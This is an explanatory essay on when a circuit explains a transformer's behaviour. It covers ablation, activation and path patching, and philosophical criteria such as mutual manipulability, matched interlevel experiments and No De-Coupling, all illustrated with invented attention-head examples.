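# When does a circuit explain a neural network's behaviour? Tests from the philosophy of mechanism

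## Circuits and the experiments used to find them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Researchers therefore study the trained network by experiment. They look for the parts involved in some behaviour, interfere with them, and watch what happens. They often then propose a circuit, a small set of parts and connections, as the explanation of the behaviour.

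For about three decades, philosophers of science have asked when a part belongs to the mechanism behind a phenomenon in biology or neuroscience, and when the description of a mechanism is complete. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers want the same kind of explanation as biologists and neuroscientists, and that they could use the philosophy to judge their own work. Applying the philosophy to a network requires knowing what the network's parts are and what the experiments do to them.

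### The parts of a transformer

Most circuit studies concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its components then change the vector at each position only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Researchers say that a component reads from the stream when it computes its input from it, and writes to the stream when it adds its output.

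Each layer contains two types of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working at the last word computes a weight for each word so far, takes a weighted mix of what the stream holds at those positions, and writes a transformed version of the mix at its own position. The heads of one layer run side by side and their outputs simply add up. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), treat each position separately, passing its vector through a bank of artificial neurons and writing the result. If h is the stream that enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

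h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, a matrix multiplication turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. The final vector is the sum of the initial vector and everything the heads and feed-forward layers added to the stream, so researchers can ask how much any one component contributed directly to a given token's logit.

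All of this makes a computational graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first node's output is part of the second's input. Because every component takes the whole sum as input, each has arrows to all the components in later layers. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, has thousands of arrows. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph that is responsible for some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still uses a version of this definition, but also allows nodes that are learned patterns of activation instead of whole heads or layers.

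The reason for that extension is that networks do not divide naturally into the units engineers built them from, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A single neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated things. A head in a circuit may therefore have other functions, and an experiment on the whole head interferes with all of them.

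### Measuring a behaviour

The word "behaviour" needs an equally definite meaning. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) define a behaviour by the input-output pairs on a chosen dataset, and warn that an explanation that fits one dataset will not in general fit another.

The smallest useful dataset is a pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it should continue with "Paris". The usual measure on such a pair is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". It is positive when the model rates "Rome" as more likely than "Paris".

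Probability is a worse measure for this purpose than the logit difference. Components add to logits, and probability depends on the logits exponentially, so a head that adds 2 to the right logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of any component that raises both cities' logits equally, such as one that favours place names. But it can mislead when an intervention destroys the computation. If the model strongly favours Paris, with a logit difference of −4, and the intervention leaves both cities with the same score, the difference rises to 0, which looks like a move towards Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately for this reason.

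### Overwriting an activation

The interventions all follow the same procedure but differ in the value they insert. The experimenter runs the model, replaces a component's output (its activation) with another value, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and compares the result with the undisturbed run. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) places this procedure in the statistical theory of causal mediation. The network is treated as a causal graph in which the component lies between input and output, and the change in the output measures the component's indirect effect.

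In an invented example, a model has a logit difference of 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. One late head, the "city head", attends to the landmark and writes the city directly into the output. It contributes 3 to the difference on the Colosseum prompt and −3 on the Louvre prompt, and the rest of the model contributes 1 and −1. The head also slightly raises the logits of all place names on both prompts.

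*Zero ablation* replaces the head's activation with zeros. On the Colosseum prompt, this reduces the logit difference from 4 to 1 and removes the small push towards place names. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual output as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

*Mean ablation* replaces the head's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. If the set consists of these two, the contributions of 3 and −3 cancel and the difference again falls to 1, but the push towards place names remains because it is the same on both. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set, so its effect depends on which prompts are in the set.

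*Resample ablation* replaces the head's value with its value on another input, here the Louvre prompt. The head then writes Paris into a run about the Colosseum, and the difference falls to −2.

With a deliberately chosen second prompt, resample ablation becomes one direction of *activation patching*, the copying of an activation from one run into another. Researchers call the run with the behaviour of interest clean and the other corrupted. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, as in the last example, is noising. It tests whether the clean activation was necessary to keep the behaviour up. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is denoising, and it tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Denoising takes three runs:

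1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the Louvre prompt and record the logit difference, −4.
3. Run the Louvre prompt again with the city head's stored activation in place of its own. The head now contributes 3 instead of −3, and the difference rises to 2.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a share of the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

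(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

Noising and denoising can identify different components. If a behaviour needs two components together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough alone, denoising them one at a time finds both, while noising them one at a time finds neither. Denoising can also miss earlier parts of a circuit, because a late component's clean activation already reflects clean input from everything before it, so patching that component alone can restore the behaviour entirely.

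The choice of second prompt matters as much as the direction of patching, because patching traces only what differs between the two runs. Patching with the Louvre prompt finds components that deal with the landmark, while using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would find those that deal with the language. Some experimenters produce the corrupted run by adding random noise to the landmark's initial vector instead of naming another landmark, which can change the result. Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and found a peak effect two to five times as high with noise as with a substituted name. They suspect that noise pushes the network outside its normal operating conditions.

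### Changing a single connection

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the component. *Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised, changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest alone. A network of two layers shows how. Let x be the input, f₀ the first layer and f₁ the second, each adding its output to the stream. The network computes

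f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input occurs four times, once for each route through the network. Give each occurrence its own label:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If x₃ is the Louvre prompt and the other three inputs are the Colosseum prompt, the second layer receives the first layer's Louvre output, but the first layer's direct contribution to the final sum doesn't change. Any change in the logits must have come through the connection from f₀ to f₁.

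Path patching can distinguish between direct and indirect effects. One head may affect the output only through a second head, or it may write to the output directly while the second head reads it and strengthens the signal. Patching either head as a whole gives the same result in both cases. Patching the direct path from the first head to the output has an effect only if the first head writes to the output directly.

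### Which kind of part?

When a cyclist pedals harder, a bicycle's chain passes on the extra force and the rear wheel turns faster. In this report's terms, the chain is a constituent of the mechanism. The speedometer is a correlate, because its reading changes with the wheel's speed but does nothing to produce it. The frame is a standing condition, because the bicycle can't be ridden without it, yet it stays the same however hard the cyclist pedals.

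Removing the chain, the frame or the speedometer can stop the bicycle. Removing the speedometer does so if someone pulls its sensor off the fork and leaves it hanging in the spokes, where it blocks the wheel.

Ablation has the same ambiguity. Add two more invented heads to the model with the city head. A "bystander head" reads the landmark and writes something different for the Colosseum and the Louvre, but no later component responds to the difference. An output of all zeros, however, never occurs in normal running, and a later feed-forward layer reacts to it by writing 3 points against Rome. A "constant head" writes the same vector on both prompts, and without that vector the city head attends to the wrong word and loses its 3 points. Here is the logit difference on the Colosseum prompt, which starts at 4, after each intervention:

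| Head | Zero ablation | Mean over both prompts | Louvre activation patched in |
|---|---|---|---|
| City head (constituent) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Bystander head (correlate) | 1 | 4, or lower if the average is also an unfamiliar value | 4 |
| Constant head (standing condition) | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Someone who saw only the zero-ablation column would report that the three heads are equally important. Patching identifies the city head but doesn't distinguish the bystander from the constant head. To tell those two apart, the experimenter has to record what each head does on the two prompts without intervening on it.

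A patch can also mislead. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement value lowers performance. It may delete information that the model was using, or it may insert false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives conflicting signals that it never met in training. They call the second effect spoofing. To estimate its size, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage and compared the resulting loss with the loss under other ablations, on a task in which GPT-2 small has to supply a name. For the median component, the least damaging constant caused only 11.1 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of the loss under resampling. None of these replacements carries any information about the input, so the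 excess loss under the other three methods is due to spoofing, which on these figures accounts for most of what a typical ablation measures.

Activations from a closely matched prompt did much better, at 88.9 per cent. This supports using carefully paired prompts, although a matched prompt shares most of its words with the original and so may leave useful information in place.

Whether a head counts as a standing condition depends on the phenomenon being explained. A head that detects English text does the same thing on the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, so it is a standing condition for the phenomenon "names the right city". If we compare English prompts with Italian ones, the same head's activity varies with the input and may well help produce the behaviour. This is why a circuit claim needs a stated range of inputs.

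### Explaining by causes and explaining by parts

The "new mechanists" are the philosophers who have thought hardest about such sorting. They include Stuart Glennan, William Bechtel, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, who from the 1990s on based their account of explanation on case studies, mostly in biology, instead of on laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the minimal definition that many of them have since adopted: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. The new mechanists also adopted the philosopher Wesley Salmon's distinction between etiological explanations, which give a phenomenon's earlier causes, and constitutive explanations, which describe what goes on inside it. For example, an etiological explanation of why a balloon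 expands is that somebody heated it, and a constitutive one is that the molecules inside move faster and strike the skin harder.

Both kinds of explanation are available when a language model answers "Rome". The answer's causal history includes the training texts that mention the Colosseum and Rome together, and the user who typed the prompt. A circuit offers a constitutive explanation, which describes what the heads and feed-forward layers do between the prompt and the answer. Salmon said little about what makes something a working part in a constitutive explanation, and his successors made that their main subject. They use the term "constitutive relevance" for the relation that the chain has to the turning of the wheel and that the speedometer lacks. Their criteria for it require more than showing that the wheel stops when a part is removed.

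## Criteria for belonging to a mechanism

Neuroscientists have two basic ways to test whether a neuron helps to produce a behaviour. They can disturb the neuron and watch the behaviour, or set off the behaviour and watch the neuron. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver combined the two into a criterion for constitutive relevance called mutual manipulability. Other philosophers found a flaw in it, and Craver and two colleagues replaced it in 2021, but the replacement also has critics. Nearly all of this dispute applies to experiments on neural networks. The philosophers discuss worms, kidneys and bicycles, however, so the applications to attention heads and prompts below go beyond what they wrote.

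### Mutual manipulability

The roundworm *C. elegans* backs up when something touches its head, and one of the cells involved is a touch-sensitive neuron, ALML. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate the 2007 criterion. Applied to the worm, three conditions are together enough to show that ALML's firing belongs to the mechanism for backing up:

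1. ALML is part of the worm.
2. Some change to ALML's firing changes the worm's backing up.
3. Some change to the worm's backing up changes ALML's firing.

Craver gave a separate condition for irrelevance: a part doesn't belong if neither kind of change is possible. Write B for the bottom-up condition (changing the part changes the phenomenon), T for the top-down condition (changing the phenomenon changes the part) and R for constitutive relevance. For anything that is a part of the system, the two rules are:

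B and T → R

not B and not T → not R

Neither rule applies when only one of B and T holds, and Craver and colleagues call relevance indeterminate in such cases.

The three invented heads from the previous section show how much mutual manipulability leaves open. The city head satisfies both conditions. The constant head satisfies B, because zero-ablating it weakens the answer. But its output is the same on both prompts, so it fails T and its status is undecided. The bystander head is a worse problem, because mutual manipulability admits it even though it contributes nothing to the answer. Its activity differs between the two prompts, which satisfies T if a change of prompt counts as a change to the phenomenon. Zero-ablating it also weakens the answer, if only by disturbing a later layer, and condition 2 requires only *some* change that makes a difference.

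Craver himself seems to have wanted a stricter criterion than his two rules provide. Many brain scanners measure the rise in blood flow that occurs in the brain when people perform cognitive tasks. In 2007 he argued that this rise is not part of the mechanism for the task, because people can still perform the task when the rise is prevented. But T holds and B fails in this case, so his rules leave it undecided. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, cite the passage as evidence that he treated the two manipulation conditions as necessary as well as sufficient. They add that he needed to, since he judged explanations by whether they mention all and only the relevant components, and a merely sufficient condition can't show that a component is irrelevant. They had already defended this reading in 2017, and Craver and colleagues rejected it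 in 2021, arguing that Craver had described the criterion only as sufficient.

### Why nobody can intervene on a whole

Conditions 2 and 3 depend on what it is to change one thing "by" changing another. Craver took his answer from the philosopher James Woodward, who defines causation by way of ideal interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible ideal intervention on X would change Y while everything off the route from X to Y stays fixed. An intervention on X is ideal with respect to Y if it meets four requirements:

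- it causes X to change;
- it overrides X's other causes;
- it affects Y only by way of X;
- it is not correlated with any other cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

A barometer shows why the third requirement matters. A fall in air pressure moves the needle and also brings rain, but by a route that doesn't involve the needle. Pushing the needle down by hand is an ideal intervention, and no rain follows. Overwriting a head's activation comes unusually close to this ideal, because the inserted value replaces whatever the head would have computed and can affect the output only through what later components read from it. Neuroscientists can seldom intervene this precisely with drugs and electrodes.

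The problem is with the top-down direction. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) argue that an ideal intervention on a phenomenon with respect to its constituents is impossible. Besides Woodward's definitions, they use two premises that most new mechanists accept. The first is that a phenomenon supervenes on its constituents, which means that it can't change unless at least one of them changes. The second is that constitution isn't causation. The worm's backing up doesn't cause ALML's firing, because the firing is part of the backing up. Suppose that an ideal intervention on the backing up also changes ALML's firing.

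1. The intervention causes the change in the backing up.
2. Because the phenomenon can't change alone, whatever changes it also changes some constituent. In this case the constituent is ALML's firing, so the intervention causes that too.
3. It could do so in three ways: through the whole to the part, through the part to the whole, or to each by a separate route.
4. The first two ways require a causal link between whole and part, which the second premise excludes.
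5. The intervention therefore reaches ALML by a route that bypasses the phenomenon, so it violates the third requirement and isn't ideal.

The argument applies beyond worms. Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate it with the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched because certain cells release potassium and lose pressure. The touch is a common cause of the folding and the potassium release. An intervention that reaches its targets by several routes at once is "fat-handed", and on this argument every intervention on a phenomenon is fat-handed. If mutual manipulability is necessary for belonging to a mechanism, then no part would belong to any mechanism, and if it is only sufficient, no part could ever satisfy it.

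Several philosophers have tried to avoid the contradiction by giving up a premise. Bert Leuridan accepts that constitution is a kind of causation, with whole and part causing each other. Woodward later relaxed his definition of an intervention so that it may also act on whatever its target supervenes on, but Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that whole and part then count as causes of each other, which contradicts the second premise again. Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, splits the phenomenon into temporal parts, so that a component is causally related to a stage of the phenomenon rather than to the whole phenomenon. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, keep fat-handed interventions but require them to hit exactly one target on each level.

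Experimenters on networks face the same obstacle. They can't first change a model's answer and then see whether a head's activity changes. A new prompt affects the head before it affects the answer, and overwriting the answer directly can't affect any head because the heads have already run.

### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues accept that wholes and parts can't be cause and effect, and they no longer speak of intervening on the whole. They redescribe the phenomenon as a process that starts with an input, the tap on the worm's head, and ends with an output, the backward movement, with the activities of the parts in between. An apparent intervention on the whole is then an intervention on its input, which comes before ALML fires and so can cause it to fire.

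On this account, constitutive relevance is causal betweenness: the input contributes to producing the part's activity, and that activity contributes to producing the output. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already proposed something similar. Craver and colleagues then list what would be enough to show that a part lies between input and output. They call the list the matched interlevel experiments criterion, and it has four conditions:

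- **Inhibition:** supply the input while suppressing the part, and the output changes or fails to appear. (Tap the worm with ALML disabled, and it doesn't back up.)
- **Stimulation:** drive the part directly, and the output appears. (Send current into ALML, and the worm backs up without a tap.)
- **Top-down:** supply the input, check that the output occurs, and find the part active. (Tap the worm and record ALML firing as it backs up.)
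- **Matching:** the activity in the inhibition and stimulation experiments is of the same kind as the activity in the top-down experiment, and the ranges of its values overlap.

Two examples illustrate the last condition. In the first, a tap makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, whereas an experimenter's stimulation makes it fire steadily at 80 spikes a second. Both count as "activation", but the worm's response to the steady firing doesn't show what the bursts do. In the second, brushing the worm's head with a hair raises ALML's firing rate, and the firing rate can affect whether the cell dies, since extreme stimulation kills it. But brushing can't kill ALML, because the two effects involve different firing rates.

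Craver and colleagues admit that the condition is vague, since they can't say in general what makes two activities the same kind or how far the ranges must overlap. Even so, it is clear enough to handle the bystander head. Neurons are often silent, but the bystander head never outputs all zeros in normal running, so an experiment that sets its output to zero is mismatched. When the experiment instead inserts the head's Louvre activation, which is within its normal range, the answer stays the same and the head fails the inhibition test.

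### Two kidneys and a bottom bracket

Meeting all four conditions is sufficient for relevance, but Craver and colleagues deny that it is necessary. They describe two kinds of constituent that the experiments miss.

People have two kidneys, and either can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma by itself. If a surgeon removes one, the other takes over and the concentration stays the same, so the removed kidney fails the inhibition test even though it had been contributing. Networks with several components for the same job produce the same false negative. The stimulation test has the opposite weakness, which Craver and colleagues don't mention. Like denoising, it misses a head that works only together with another. Accounts that define constituents as members of jointly sufficient sets may handle both cases better.

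The other example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed shell in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. The bicycle doesn't work without it. But nobody can make the bicycle go by stimulating the bracket, and the bracket doesn't change when the rider pedals, so it fails both the stimulation and the top-down tests. Craver and colleagues call it a standing condition and still count it as a component, because it is part of an event between the pedalling and the moving. In his 2007 book, Craver had excluded background conditions; for example, he didn't count a beating heart as part of the mechanism for completing a word. The constant head is the bracket's counterpart in a network, so whether it counts as a component depends on which of Craver's two positions one accepts, and no further experiment will settle that.

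### Three readings of "between"

Baumgartner and Casini have two main complaints about the 2021 criterion. The first is that it gives only a sufficient condition for belonging to a mechanism, so nobody can use it to rule a part out. A part that fails one of the conditions may be a correlate, or it may be a redundant component, like a second kidney. The criterion therefore can't support the 2007 argument for excluding blood flow, or test whether an explanation contains only relevant parts. This is a serious loss for circuit research, because a circuit is a claim about which parts to leave out as well as which to include.

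They also argue that the new account no longer describes constitution, only ordinary causal explanation of the steps between an input and an output. On their view, tapping the worm changes the input to the phenomenon, but the phenomenon is the relation between taps and movements, and changing that relation would require something like rewiring the worm's brain (for a network, retraining). Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, likewise argues that the 2021 account reduces constitution to causal mediation. Interpretability researchers may not mind, since many of them describe their own method as causal mediation analysis. But they can't then assume that philosophers have identified a relation beyond mediation that their experiments detect.

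The second complaint is that "causally between" has three possible meanings, none of which fits the criterion.

The part may simply lie on a causal path from input to output. In that case, the top-down experiment shows that the input affects the part, and either the inhibition or the stimulation experiment shows that the part affects the output. The criterion also requires the third experiment and the matching condition, which add nothing here.

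The part may have to belong to a process that passes an influence along, so that the same activity is both an effect of the input and a cause of the output. A path alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and hair grows if testosterone falls below a threshold. If the drug can't lower testosterone that far, there is a path from drug to testosterone to hair, but no dose affects hair growth. Matching looks like an attempt to exclude such cases, but Baumgartner and Casini give a counterexample showing that it doesn't exclude all of them.

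*Modulation.* To include the bracket, "between" would have to cover things that influence the process without being influenced by the input. But then gravity, mild temperatures and oxygen would also be constituents of cycling. Craver's 2007 criterion could have excluded these by admitting only parts of the bicycle, but the 2021 account no longer requires constituents to be parts of any object. A network has a sharp boundary, so a researcher could restore the restriction and admit only parts of the network. The restricted criterion would still admit the constant head and every fixed number the network adds to its activations regardless of the prompt.

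### A part that passes every test and transmits nothing

The counterexample has an input, an output and two parts between them, each of which is either on or off. The other part is on exactly when the input is on. What the tested part does, and what the output responds to, depends on a background context with three possible states. Baumgartner and Casini choose the rules so that each experiment succeeds in one context:

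| Context | The tested part is on | The output is on | Inhibition | Stimulation | Top-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | when both parts are on | succeeds | fails | fails |
| 2 | never, unless an experimenter turns it on | when the tested part is on | fails | succeeds | fails |
| 3 | when the input is on | when the other part is on | fails | fails | succeeds |

In context 1, an experimenter supplies the input, and the output comes on. Turning the tested part off turns the output off, so inhibition succeeds. In context 2, turning the tested part on turns the output on, so stimulation succeeds. In context 3, the input turns on the tested part and the output comes on too, as the top-down experiment requires. Matching holds because "on" is the same state throughout, so the tested part is a constituent by the 2021 criterion.

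Yet the tested part never transmits anything from input to output. In contexts 1 and 2 the input has no effect on it, and in context 3 it has no effect on the output. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that, on the process reading, the criterion isn't even sufficient.

The same structure could occur in a language model. Suppose that the behaviour is answering "Rome" when a prompt names the Colosseum, and that the prompts are travel-guide entries, quiz questions and plain sentences, each in a Colosseum and a Louvre version. A "carrier head" is active whenever the prompt names the Colosseum. A "suspect head" behaves differently in each type of prompt:

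- In travel-guide entries it is active whatever the landmark, and later layers produce "Rome" only if both heads are active.
- In quiz questions it is inactive whatever the landmark, and later layers produce "Rome" only if it is active. Left alone, the model never gives the right answer.
- In plain sentences it is active when the prompt names the Colosseum, but later layers respond only to the carrier head.

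A researcher who runs each experiment on a different type of prompt may conclude that a head carries a landmark's identity to the model's answer when it doesn't do so on any prompt. For example, ablating the head may stop the model from answering "Rome" only on travel-guide entries, activating it may produce "Rome" only on quiz questions, and the head may respond to the Colosseum only in plain sentences. Averaging each experiment's results over an equal mixture of the three types doesn't reveal the error, because each experiment shows an effect on a third of the prompts, which makes every average positive.

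The remedy is to run all the experiments on the same prompts. As the table shows, the suspect head fails two of the three experiments within every prompt type. Activation patching on a matched pair of prompts is a stronger test because it checks several of the conditions at once. If denoising a head moves the answer towards "Rome", the head's activity must differ between the Colosseum and Louvre versions of the prompt, and that difference must affect the output. The inserted value also matches one that the head produces when the behaviour occurs normally. The suspect head fails this test on all three prompt types. On travel-guide entries and quiz questions, the inserted activation is identical to the one it replaces, and on plain sentences it has no effect.

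Baumgartner and Casini recommend essentially this test for the process reading. They propose varying the input in a stable context while holding the other route at the value it would have had without the change, and checking whether the output still responds. Patching one head between two versions of a prompt does the same thing, because the carrier head keeps its original value. If the behaviour needs both heads at once, noising is the better choice.

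### The No De-Coupling theory

Baumgartner and Casini also have a theory of their own, which they first set out in 2017 in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*. Earlier accounts had failed because nobody can change a phenomenon without also changing its constituents. They make this impossibility the definition of constitution. A part belongs to the mechanism if, and only if, it is a member of some set of parts that meets four conditions:

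- **Parthood:** whenever the members of the set are jointly active, their activity takes place within an occurrence of the phenomenon.
- **Coupling:** every cause of the phenomenon, among the variables under study, is also a cause of a change in at least one member of the set.
- **Minimality:** if any member is left out, the remaining members no longer satisfy coupling.
- **No De-Coupling:** the coupling persists however many further variables researchers add to the study.

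Their example is a cruising car. The engine, the transmission of its momentum to the axle and the turning wheels are constituents of the cruise, but the air conditioning, which also runs off the engine, is not. Starting the engine starts both the cruise and the air conditioning, so the two often change together. But every cause of the cruise also changes one of these constituents, so the air conditioning is superfluous and minimality excludes it.

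Because the four conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, they can in principle rule things out. Both kidneys qualify, possibly as members of different sets. The bottom bracket doesn't, because no common cause connects it with the bicycle's movement. The conditions also mean that no single experiment can prove constitution. Researchers have to keep looking for a cause of the phenomenon that leaves the whole set unchanged. If a long and varied search fails, constitution is the best explanation of the failure. Finding such a cause shows that the set doesn't qualify, but any one of its members may still belong to another set that does.

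Şerban and Holm (2020), in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, argue that this describes neuroscientists' work on memory better than mutual manipulability does. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a blog post, turns the critics' own argument against the theory by arguing that a part and the whole it helps make up aren't distinct things, so no cause can reach them by separate routes. Woodward makes a related objection to the term "common cause". Baumgartner and Casini reply that the label doesn't matter, because the whole and the part are not identical, so the routes to them differ.

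### Does every complete cut through a network qualify?

The theory is useful to circuit researchers only if it picks out something smaller than a whole stage of the network. Baumgartner and Casini don't consider whether it does, but a simple test gives an answer. A complete cut is a set of activations that every route from the prompt to the output passes through. The residual stream after any layer, taken at all positions, is a complete cut because later layers compute only from what it contains. GPT-2 small has 13 of these cuts, one before the first layer and one after each of its 12 layers. The test takes the model's output as the phenomenon and treats each cut as a set with one member.

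Suppose first that only prompts count as causes of the phenomenon. Then all 13 cuts satisfy all four conditions:

- The activations occur during the run, so parthood holds.
- The output is a function of the cut, so no prompt can change the output without changing the cut, and coupling holds.
- A set with one member has nothing to spare, so minimality holds.
- No new prompt can find a way round the cut, so No De-Coupling holds.

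This is true of every behaviour the model has, so it doesn't identify which heads are responsible for which behaviour. The bystander head also qualifies if the prompts differ only in the landmark, because its activity changes whenever the answer does.

Suppose instead that an experimenter's overwrites also count as causes. Overwriting the city head changes the answer and leaves the bystander untouched, which rightly disqualifies the bystander. But overwriting something in the last layer changes the answer while leaving all the earlier cuts untouched, which disqualifies them as well. Only the final vector, from which the model computes its logits, still qualifies. Any set without it fails, because an experimenter can change the answer by overwriting the final vector alone, leaving the set untouched. Any larger set that includes it fails minimality, because the final vector is coupled with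 the output by itself. The city head is therefore no longer a constituent, even though it contributes most to producing the answer.

So every complete cut qualifies if the causes are prompts, but only the last one does if the causes include overwrites. A defender of the theory could object that a car's cruise is more than the turning of its wheels, and that a model's behaviour is likewise more than its output. That may be right, but the researcher would then need a description of the behaviour that covers its intermediate steps without just listing activations. Circuit studies usually measure only the output. They can use the theory's method of refutation by looking for a way to change the behaviour that leaves the proposed circuit unchanged.

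### From conditions to experiments

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats any component that takes part in a network's computation from input to output as a possible entity in a mechanism, so the condition of parthood excludes very little. Researchers can test the other conditions with experiments, mostly on matched clean and corrupted prompts.

| Condition | Experiment on a network | Result that satisfies it |
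|---|---|---|
| Parthood (2007 criterion; No De-Coupling) | Locate the component in the computational graph | It lies on a route from prompt to output |
| Top-down condition, read literally (2007) | Retrain the model so that the behaviour itself changes | The component's activity changes too |
| Irrelevance (2007) | Patch the component in both directions and record it on both prompts | No effect on the output, and no difference in activity |
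| Inhibition (2021) | Run the clean prompt with the component's corrupted activation (noising) | The behaviour weakens or disappears |
| Stimulation (2021) | Run the corrupted prompt with the component's clean activation (denoising) | The behaviour appears |
| Top-down (2021) | Record the component on both prompts without intervening | The behaviour occurs on the clean prompt, and the component's activity differs from that on the corrupted one |
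| Matching (2021) | Compare the inserted values with the recorded ones | They are of the same kind and range; zeros usually fail |
| Stable context (after the two-path counterexample) | Run all the 2021 experiments on the same prompt pairs | The component passes within each type of prompt, not only on average |
| Coupling (No De-Coupling) | Search for prompts that change the output but leave every member of the circuit unchanged | The search finds none |
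| Minimality (No De-Coupling) | Drop each member in turn and repeat the search | The search now finds some |
| No De-Coupling | Repeat the search with new kinds of prompt and with overwrites elsewhere in the network | The search still finds none |

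## What a complete explanation must contain

Tests for constitutive relevance can show whether a given part belongs to a mechanism, but not whether a description includes every part that belongs. Suppose that a researcher correctly identifies three heads that pass all the tests, but a fourth, which nobody tested, contributes half of the effect. A list of the three would be a poor explanation because it leaves out a large part of the mechanism.

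Craver wrote in 2007 that a good constitutive explanation describes all and only the entities, activities, properties and organisational features relevant to the phenomenon. An explanation that meets this norm is explanatorily complete. A circuit fails the norm if it includes a bystander head or omits the fourth head.

The norm also requires more than a list of parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of the masses of its grains, with a mantle clock, whose parts must be in the right places and move at the right times. A full list of the clock's parts therefore doesn't explain how it keeps time. An explanation of a network must likewise include what each head does and which other components it reads from.

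### Redescriptions and sketches

Explanations can fall short of the norm by any amount. The least informative are phenomenal models, which describe a mechanism's inputs and outputs but nothing inside it. Siegel and Craver's example, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, is the claim that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue". "The model answers 'Rome' because it has learned where landmarks are" is the same kind of statement. Siegel and Craver say that a model must reveal some details of the underlying mechanism to count as a constitutive explanation, but needn't reveal all of them.

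A *mechanism sketch* describes some of the mechanism and leaves gaps. Craver's best-known example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the action potential, the electrical pulse that a neuron fires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* recounts, the model gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but not to the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. "Channel" was then what Craver calls a filler term, a placeholder for something that scientists hoped to identify later. Circuit diagrams can contain filler terms too. A box labelled "feed-forward layers look up the city" may be correct, but it doesn't explain how the layers do this.

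### When detail stops helping

Critics including Robert Batterman, Collin Rice and Mazviita Chirimuuta have attacked the new mechanists over the idea that every added detail improves an explanation. They argue that leaving details out can make an explanation better, or at least no worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates irrelevant detail with a shattered window, using Michael Strevens's account of explanation. Many facts about the impact affect exactly how the window shatters but not whether it shatters, so they don't belong in an explanation of why it broke. Craver denies that he ever thought more detail was always better. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details.

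Neural networks are a hard case for anyone who does hold that view, because a researcher with a copy of a model can print all its weights and every activation on a given prompt. If detail alone made an explanation good, this printout would be the best possible explanation, and interpretability research would be unnecessary. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, raises the same problem for neuroscience. Without simplification, a model of the brain may be as complex as the phenomenon it is supposed to explain. This is known as Bonini's paradox, in which a model becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete.

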